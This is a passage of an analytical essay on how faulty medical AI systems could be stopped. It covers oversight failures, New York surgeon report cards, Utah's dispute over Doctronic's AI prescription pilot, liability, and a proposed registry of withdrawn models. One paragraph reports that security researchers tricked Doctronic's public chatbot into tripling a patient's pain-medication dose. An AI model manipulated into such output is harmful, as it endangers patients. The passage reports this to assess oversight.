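Paterson's underperformance had therefore been detected at least eight years before he was removed. He treated many patients and helped the trust meet its waiting-time targets. Managers handled the complaints as a confidential personnel matter and did not tell patients. Kennedy blamed weak and indecisive leadership. Spire let Paterson practise in its hospitals without employing him. It earned money from his operations and could treat his competence as mainly the trust's concern. The inquiry called the system "dysfunctional at almost every level".

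Some of the colleagues who reported Paterson also had reason to regret it, because the GMC later scrutinised them for having worked with him.

An AI system with a serious fault could stay in use in the same way. The hospital may see the errors but assume the developer is investigating, while the developer assumes the hospital's clinicians are catching them.

### Surgeons who left after publicity

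New York has published death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s, and the publicity seems to have led some of the worst to stop operating there without any order from a board. *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that about one in five surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass operations in the state within two years of a report, compared with about one in 20 of the other surgeons.

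Surgeons and hospitals neither gained market share from good results nor lost it from bad ones, so patients did not drive out the surgeons who left. The pressure to leave more likely came from hospitals, colleagues or the surgeons' own embarrassment.

Some of the surgeons who left may have been unlucky rather than bad, and some may have gone to operate in another state. Publicity also gives surgeons a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led to this selection and to worse outcomes for sicker patients.

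Published scores might influence AI developers more than they influenced patients in New York, because a hospital buying software can compare products more easily than a patient with chest pain can compare surgeons. But a developer could improve its score by making the system hand more of the difficult cases to humans, so the scores should include the share of cases the system hands over.

### Utah's medical board asks for a suspension

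In Utah, the doctors who wanted to stop an AI system had no power to do it. The state's Medical Licensing Board only advises the Division of Professional Licensing, which has formal authority over licences. That division and the state's AI office agreed to Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot. Alan Smith, the board's chair, says he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news after it began in January 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

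On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the AI prescription pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without it patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. At a March meeting, he had said he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

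The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the state could cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the purpose of Utah's open-meetings law. The department told KUER that it had no legal duty to consult the board.

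Each side suspected the other's motives. The board warned in its letter against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety, and the department replied that it had no interest in any company's profits. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which wants states to license AI services, told the Inquirer that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears.

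The signatures slightly support Meier's explanation. All 11 signatories were clinicians (eight physicians and three physician assistants), and neither of the board's two public members signed. But the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that both public members were present on 21 May, when the board ratified the letter unanimously. Even if doctors do fear for their income, that doesn't affect whether a patient with an ulcer should keep taking a blood thinner.

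The AI office has a conflict of its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the legislature told it both to protect the public and to foster innovation. It may therefore be reluctant to halt its best-known project, even though it has no money at stake.

Physician review was a good reason not to treat the pilot as an emergency, but it did little to answer the board's wider complaint, because the plan was to reduce that review. The AI office's own draft bill, published in November, defines meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that checking a sample of outputs would not count, nor would checking an output after it reached the patient. By that definition, the later phases of Doctronic's pilot have no meaningful review.

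Public Citizen, which has long criticised medical boards for disciplining too few doctors, also urged the AI office to defer to this board (Public Citizen, 2026). In July, it and ten other organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press boards across the country to oppose AI renewals (Public Citizen, 2026). Daniel Aaron, a law professor and doctor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the pilot, partly because he expected it to produce poor data.

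The board met the AI office and outside experts on 18 June. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a complaint from one member, the physician assistant James Sutton, that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The board then set up a working group, and the AI office says it meets with the group regularly. The State of Utah told board members that the office had about 40 new proposals to evaluate and wanted the board's help with them.

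The working group reviews proposals and makes recommendations, so the board gained a say in proposals but cannot veto them. The programme kept growing. In October, Utah announced new pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

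### Five parties that could stop an AI system

Utah's dispute was between two public bodies, but companies and hospitals can usually act sooner.

| | What it knows | What it can do | Why it may delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, and complaints from many customers | Correct or retire a version on its own service | It loses sales, and plaintiffs may treat the withdrawal as an admission |
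| Host | Which version ran, and when it failed technically | Stop serving a model to all its customers | It earns money from each request and may have caused the fault |
| Hospital | What happened to its own patients | Switch off its own instance | It has paid for the system and arranged its staffing around it |
| Regulator | Mostly what others report | Order a withdrawal, if the law covers the product | It may have approved or promoted the system |
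| Insurer | Claims from many customers, often years late | Refuse cover, raise the price or set conditions | It collects premiums now and pays claims later |

The hospital is usually best placed to act first, because it sees the patients and needs nobody's permission. Some hospitals now design an AI tool's off switch before launching the tool (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). Staff may each assume that somebody else will press the switch, so it would help to name one clinician on each shift who may stop the system without asking permission. It would also help to require a second person's approval to restart it.

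Doctronic sells directly to patients, so its pilot has no hospital in this role and more depends on the company. In March, security researchers tricked its public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication. They said that flaws persisted after they told the company, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*. Utah's renewal system has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks, so the incident is better evidence about how the company responds to warnings than about the pilot itself.

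The federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, told the Inquirer that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, but it has signalled that it will mostly leave them alone. Some proposed laws would weaken state regulators. Under version 2.1 of the Cicero Institute's model bill, an AI provider automatically gets a provisional licence if the state doesn't decide on its application within 90 days, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The institute's August version also required a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. Under such rules, an understaffed regulator would license systems by default and struggle to restrict them afterwards.

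Under Utah's draft bill, anyone with the "practical ability" to configure, constrain or disable an AI system that acts before a clinician reviews its output could be sued as a healthcare provider. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This would give hosts and developers a strong reason to act on warnings, but a hospital might avoid liability by giving up its own ability to disable the system.

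### Liability and private credentials instead of boards

The economist Shirley Svorny thinks licensing boards give patients little protection. In *Medical Licensing* (2008), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, she argues that the useful checks are private. Hospitals examine doctors' records before granting privileges, and insurers examine them too, because both pay when a doctor harms someone. In *Could Mandatory Caps on Medical Malpractice Damages Harm Consumers?* (2011), she adds that insurers charge risky doctors more, restrict what they may do or refuse to cover them. A doctor no insurer will cover may have to stop practising, even if the board never opens a case.

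The boards' weak record supports her argument, which is somewhat stronger for AI. An insurer can work across state lines, demand retests after updates, offer a discount to hospitals that keep a working fallback, and refuse cover without having to prove misconduct. Companies in Utah's pilots must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and Doctronic says it has a policy written for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

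However, liability works only if injured patients are paid. Take the earlier example of a system that treats 1,000 patients a day and harms four more of them when it is faulty. Suppose each injury costs the patient $300,000 and the company earns $40 per patient. Each day of delay costs patients $1.2 million, and each day of shutdown costs the company $40,000. If every injury led to full compensation, the company would switch the system off at once. If only one in 50 did, the company would expect to pay $24,000 a day and would make more money by leaving it on. It would have a financial reason to stop only if more than one injury in 30 led to full compensation.

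Detailed logs could raise that share, because a patient's lawyer could show which version gave which answer. But Michelle Mello of Stanford told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber is liable as a doctor would be, mostly because the question has not come before them.

Insurers face a different problem because instances of the same model share its faults. An insurer that covers 1,000 doctors can expect most of them to go a year without a claim, but if it covers 1,000 instances of one model, a single bad update could produce claims from all of them together. The insurer might respond by inspecting the model carefully, which would help patients, or by excluding AI from its policies, which would remove the private check.

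Liability can also make clinicians less willing to overrule an AI system. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved and 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed. It fell to 49% when participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects a jury to hear about the flag but not the false alarms has good reason to agree with the software, and this deference would inflate the software's agreement rate.

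Paterson is a difficult case for Svorny's argument. Spire, a private company, had its own credentialing process, a reputation to protect and the prospect of lawsuits, yet it let him operate for years after it learned of concerns about him. In 2017, six years after he stopped working there, it agreed to pay about £27 million towards a £37 million compensation fund. Private and public checks both failed in his case, which is a reason to have both.

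### The model that comes back under another name

A struck-off doctor can try to start again in another state, but is still one person with one set of qualifications, whereas a withdrawn model can be running at 50 clinics within a week, under a different name at each.

A withdrawn AI model could come back into use in several ways. The developer might release it as a new product with few fixes. A supplier that built on the same base model might never hear about the withdrawal. If the weights are public, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Doctors with many malpractice claims tended to end up in solo practice, and a withdrawn model could similarly end up at small clinics that want free software and have no AI committee to check where it came from.

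### A registry of withdrawn systems

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank largely because incompetent doctors could leave their records behind when they moved. A registry of AI systems could serve the same purpose. It would list each withdrawal, restriction and safety rollback, with the version involved, the reason and the cases that went wrong. Hospitals would have to check it before they switched on a new system.

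The registry's first difficulty would be recognising a model after it has been altered. Compressing a model or fine-tuning it for even one step changes its checksum, so the registry would need a declaration of which model each variant came from. Comparing models' answers could expose some false declarations, but probably not those about heavily altered copies.

Unlike a doctors' register, a family tree of models would let testers check a withdrawn variant's relatives for the same fault. When one hospital withdraws a variant, testers could test every related model within a day on the cases that variant failed. They would need to do this before anyone banned the related models, because later training may have removed the fault.

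The Data Bank's history suggests that reporting would be the harder problem. Public Citizen found in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009) that nearly half of American hospitals had never reported an action against a doctor's privileges by the end of 2007. Laura Beil's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (ProPublica, 2018) describes how a hospital in Plano, Texas, let the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch resign after disastrous operations and did not report him to the Data Bank. He moved to a hospital in Dallas, where within days one of his patients died and another was left badly disabled.

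An AI registry would be nearly useless if it copied the Data Bank's 30-day minimum for reportable restrictions, because a hospital can roll back a faulty version in an afternoon. The duty to report should depend on the reason for the change, however briefly the system was off. Hospitals would also need legal protection for reports made in good faith, as they have when they report doctors, and supplier contracts could not be allowed to forbid reporting.

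Information about the systems may become harder to get. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health-record software to disclose how its predictive tools were built and how they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic. Utah's draft bill, by contrast, would require each hospital to record which version of every AI tool it runs, which patients each tool is used on and who is told when a tool fails. Those records would supply much of what a registry needs from hospitals.

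A registry can't find a fault nobody has noticed or delete a model from anyone's computer. It would work mainly by exclusion, if hospitals refused to run unregistered models and insurers refused to cover them. That wouldn't protect a patient who uses a withdrawn model on a laptop at home for advice.
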